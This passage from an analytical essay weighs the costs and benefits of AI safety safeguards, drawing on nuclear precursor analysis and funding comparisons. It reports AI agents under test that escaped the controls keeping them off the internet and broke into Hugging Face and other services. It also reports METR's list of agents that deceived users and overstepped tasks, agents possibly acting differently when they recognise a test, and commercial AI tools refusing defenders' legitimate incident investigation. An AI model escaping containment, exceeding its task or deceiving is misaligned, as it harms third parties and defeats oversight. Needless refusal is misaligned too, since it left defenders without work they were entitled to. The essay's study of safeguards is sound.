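The last two columns are nearly the same, so the cost of the rule hardly matters. Officials would learn much more from studying how the rule could backfire than from a better estimate of its cost.

A safety rule can backfire by pushing work towards less careful developers, much as guarding one target can push terrorists towards another. Suppose a rule makes careful developers' work 10% less risky but moves some of it to developers whose methods make it twice as risky as it was before the rule. If 5% of the work moves, the total risk falls by only 4.5%. If about 9% moves, the total risk stays about the same, and if 20% moves, it rises by 12%. An analyst who looked only at the companies that obey the rule would see their work become 10% less risky in every case.

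False confidence can do similar harm. Suppose a safety test catches 40% of dangerous systems and close human supervision catches 50%. Together they miss 30%, if their failures are independent. If the developer stops supervising systems that pass the test, 60% of dangerous systems get through, compared with 50% with supervision alone.

At least one AI safeguard has already had a harmful side effect. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as running programs) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. To investigate, the company had to submit the attackers' code to commercial AI tools, which refused the work because they couldn't distinguish an attacker from a victim, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face instead ran an open Chinese model on its own servers and used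 it to review more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that this is no argument against safety measures on commercial models. That seems right, since the same refusals may stop many criminals. But nobody knows how many attacks they prevent or how much damage the delays to defenders cause, so the net effect is uncertain. Exempting verified security teams from the refusals would probably keep most of the benefit with little harm.

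### The break-ins of 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI mainly blames one highly capable model that it used only for internal research. Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also breached four other services. Anthropic found three similar cases when it checked its own agents.

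Unlike extinction, these incidents have happened, so an analyst can count them and ask how many a safeguard would have to prevent. Their cost is harder to find. OpenAI used 3 million hours of computing on specialised AI chips to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and she suggests about $7 million. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget, but that would still be a cost, because the company gave up the research it would have done on those chips.

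eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive also asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing to support cyber defence across his company's community. That amount is a demand rather than a measured loss. Neither figure includes the time Hugging Face's staff spent on the attack, any losses at the four other services or in Anthropic's three cases, or the cost of OpenAI slowing research to improve its security. The table therefore uses a range of losses.

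| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Loss of $7 million per incident | Loss of $100 million | Loss of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.4 averted a year | one every 10 years | one every 100 years |
| $100 million | 14 a year | one a year | one every 10 years |
| $1 billion | 143 a year | 10 a year | one a year |

If four incidents a year got past companies' existing safeguards and cost $7 million each, a new safeguard that prevented half of them would be worth $14 million a year. Better monitoring at $10 million a year would pay for itself, but a $100 million programme would not. More capable agents might cause a break-in at a hospital or a bank, which could easily cost far more than $7 million.

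AI companies know more about the likely effect of a safeguard than airports know about scanners, though much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails it uses on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable safeguard and could have extended it to its research at little cost. But detection helps only if someone responds, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

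METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has compiled a larger collection of cases. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and overstepping the task. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This is encouraging but partly circular, because an agent that hid the evidence would not be on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

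Experiments can fill part of this gap. A developer can run the same test thousands of times with and without a safeguard and count how often agents break the rules. If agents break them in one run in 1,000 and the safeguard halves that rate, 10,000 runs of each kind would give about ten violations without it and five with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 runs of each, the counts would be about 100 and 50, a difference very unlikely to be chance. Airport security cannot be tested against real attackers on this scale. The main weakness of these experiments is that agents may behave differently in a test than in real work, particularly if they can recognise the test.

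### What nuclear regulators learn from near misses

The break-ins may matter more as warnings than for the money they cost. Nuclear regulators use such warnings, which they call precursors, to estimate the risk of rare accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The agency looks for events that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong.

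Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The analyst takes these failures as given and estimates the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail too. If the other generator would fail one time in 50, and the crew would then fail to restore power in time one time in 20, the chance of core damage was one in 1,000. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. In the simplest version of the method, the analyst adds up these chances for all precursors and divides by the total number of years that the reactors ran. The result is the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year.

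According to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), analysts in the programme's first study found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They estimated 2.3 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every 430 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about one every 6,000. Sattison attributes the lower risk to better equipment and extra protection, but warns against inferring long-run trends from the programme's reports because the NRC repeatedly changed its methods.

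A few serious events still dominate the estimate. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. If one of those two had not happened, the estimated risk for the decade would have been about a third lower, assuming that they were equally serious. The estimate is very uncertain, but 74 events are a much better basis for one than zero meltdowns. Precursor data can also show where a measure would help. Backup diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors in the last three years, which tied the highest three-year count in the programme's history.

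The same approach would give AI safeguards a more useful break-even point. Suppose a $100 million programme prevents two agent break-ins a year. Ignoring direct savings, it breaks even if at least one in 2,000 such break-ins would otherwise cause a disaster that killed 10,000 people. Security experts could sensibly debate that number. If the only disaster they counted were the death of everyone in the United States, the threshold would be one in 68 million, and they would have no sensible way to debate it.

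Estimating the real figure would require knowing what has to go wrong between a break-in and a disaster. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues doubt that the nuclear method fits AI without major changes. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody has a comparable list for AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings.

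Multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers can also understate the risk, as it can with layers of airport security. If three barriers each fail one time in 100, multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three fail. But if any agent that gets past one barrier also gets past the others, the true chance is one in 100. AI models can also change far more from one version to the next than reactors do from one year to the next, so last year's incidents may be a poor guide to this year's risk.

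Nuclear regulators also have much better records than METR, which relied mostly on what AI companies chose to publish. American nuclear plants must report failures of safety equipment by law, NRC inspectors work at every site, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". METR has since proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a recommendation that developers decide in advance which events they will report. This would stop a company from excluding an embarrassing event after it happened.

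A log of precursors would be useful even without reliable probabilities. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behavior that led to the Hugging Face break-in emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier. A team required to review such events might have acted in May. Sattison also notes that a risk model may be inadequate if an event doesn't fit anywhere in it. AI companies could check whether their risk assessments had included agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company. Any assessment that hadn't would need revising before anyone relied on its numbers.

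### Risk reduced per dollar

When most measures pass the break-even test, funders still have to choose among them. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts worldwide spending on AI safety at just over $100 million in 2024. A budget of that size could not pay for every measure that passes, so it makes more sense to ask which measures remove the most risk per dollar. The measures and figures in this example are invented.

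| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in yearly extinction risk | Cut needed to break even | Cut per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor AI agents | $50 million | 2 in a million | 0.015 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Protect models from theft | $450 million | 5 in a million | 0.13 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| License every large model | $1 billion | 6 in a million | 0.29 in a million | 0.6 in a million |

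All three measures pass easily, and licensing alone reduces risk more than either of the others. But monitoring and theft protection together cost half as much as licensing and reduce risk more. A government that spent its whole budget on licensing because it passed the test would have made a poor choice.

Ranking the measures also avoids the largest disagreement, which is about the size of the total risk. If that risk were a tenth as large, all three reductions would shrink in proportion and their order would stay the same. Yudkowsky and LeCun could agree that monitoring is the best value for money while disagreeing about whether any measure is worth paying for. This works only if the measures address the same risk, or if the experts agree on how the total divides between different causes. Someone who thinks theft matters far more than runaway agents would rank the measures differently.

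The analyst therefore needs to know what share of the risk each measure addresses and how effective the measure is, in the same units for every measure. Jackson and colleagues say that most analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still qualitative, which makes them hard to use for setting priorities. One proposal they discuss is the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, which analysts update with new results from tests or incidents. A result about one barrier then also changes the estimate of the whole risk. However, it is difficult to get reliable starting probabilities from experts. Funders should also be careful not to favor monitoring just because its effects are the easiest to measure.

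AI safety measures, like counterterrorism, compete with cheaper ways of saving lives. A commenter on the forum post notes that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of the $10 million value of a statistical life. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. The theft rule in the earlier example, which lowers the yearly risk by one in 100,000, would save about 82,000 people worldwide on average for the same money. The rule passes the usual test with a benefit 34 times its cost, but it would save fewer than half as many lives as the charities.

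Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones wants to persuade governments, which judge spending by the value of a statistical life. It is also unclear whether charities could spend many billions and still save a life for every $5,000. The comparison with charities is still useful because it sets a much higher bar than the value of a statistical life does. To match the charities, a $1 billion AI measure would have to remove about 2.4% of a 0.1% yearly risk, and some plausible measures would remove less.

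### Acting on very small probabilities

Many people are uneasy about spending billions of dollars to remove a risk of one in several million. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that its expected value exceeds the value of what's in the wallet. Critics say that any method that recommends paying the mugger is flawed, and that the case for AI safety spending can have the same structure.

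Druzin and colleagues answer the general worry with the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action when the harm could be irreversible. The principle supports doing something about AI, but it gives little help in choosing a measure, because a measure that drives research to careless developers could also do irreversible harm.

Some critics would treat probabilities below a certain level as zero. That rule could make a seat belt seem worthless on a ten-mile drive, where the chance of dying is somewhere around one in ten million, yet wearing one is sensible because people make thousands of such trips. The result would also depend on how officials group their decisions. A thousand measures that each remove a one in 3.4 million risk would all count as worthless, while a single programme containing all of them would remove a one in 3,400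 risk and might count as essential.

A better objection is that nobody has measured the probabilities. Safety engineers know how many lives seat belts save because they have counted crashes, but an estimate that an AI rule removes one in a million of risk may be a guess by someone who supports the rule. If a government funds the proposals with the highest estimates, it will tend to select the ones whose supporters exaggerated most. A sceptic can reasonably divide such an estimate by a hundred or more, and if total risk is at the lower end of expert estimates, that would make the theft rule fail.

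This objection is much weaker against safeguards that developers can test. The $10 million monitoring system would pay for itself if it prevented two ordinary break-ins a year, so justifying it requires no claim about extinction.
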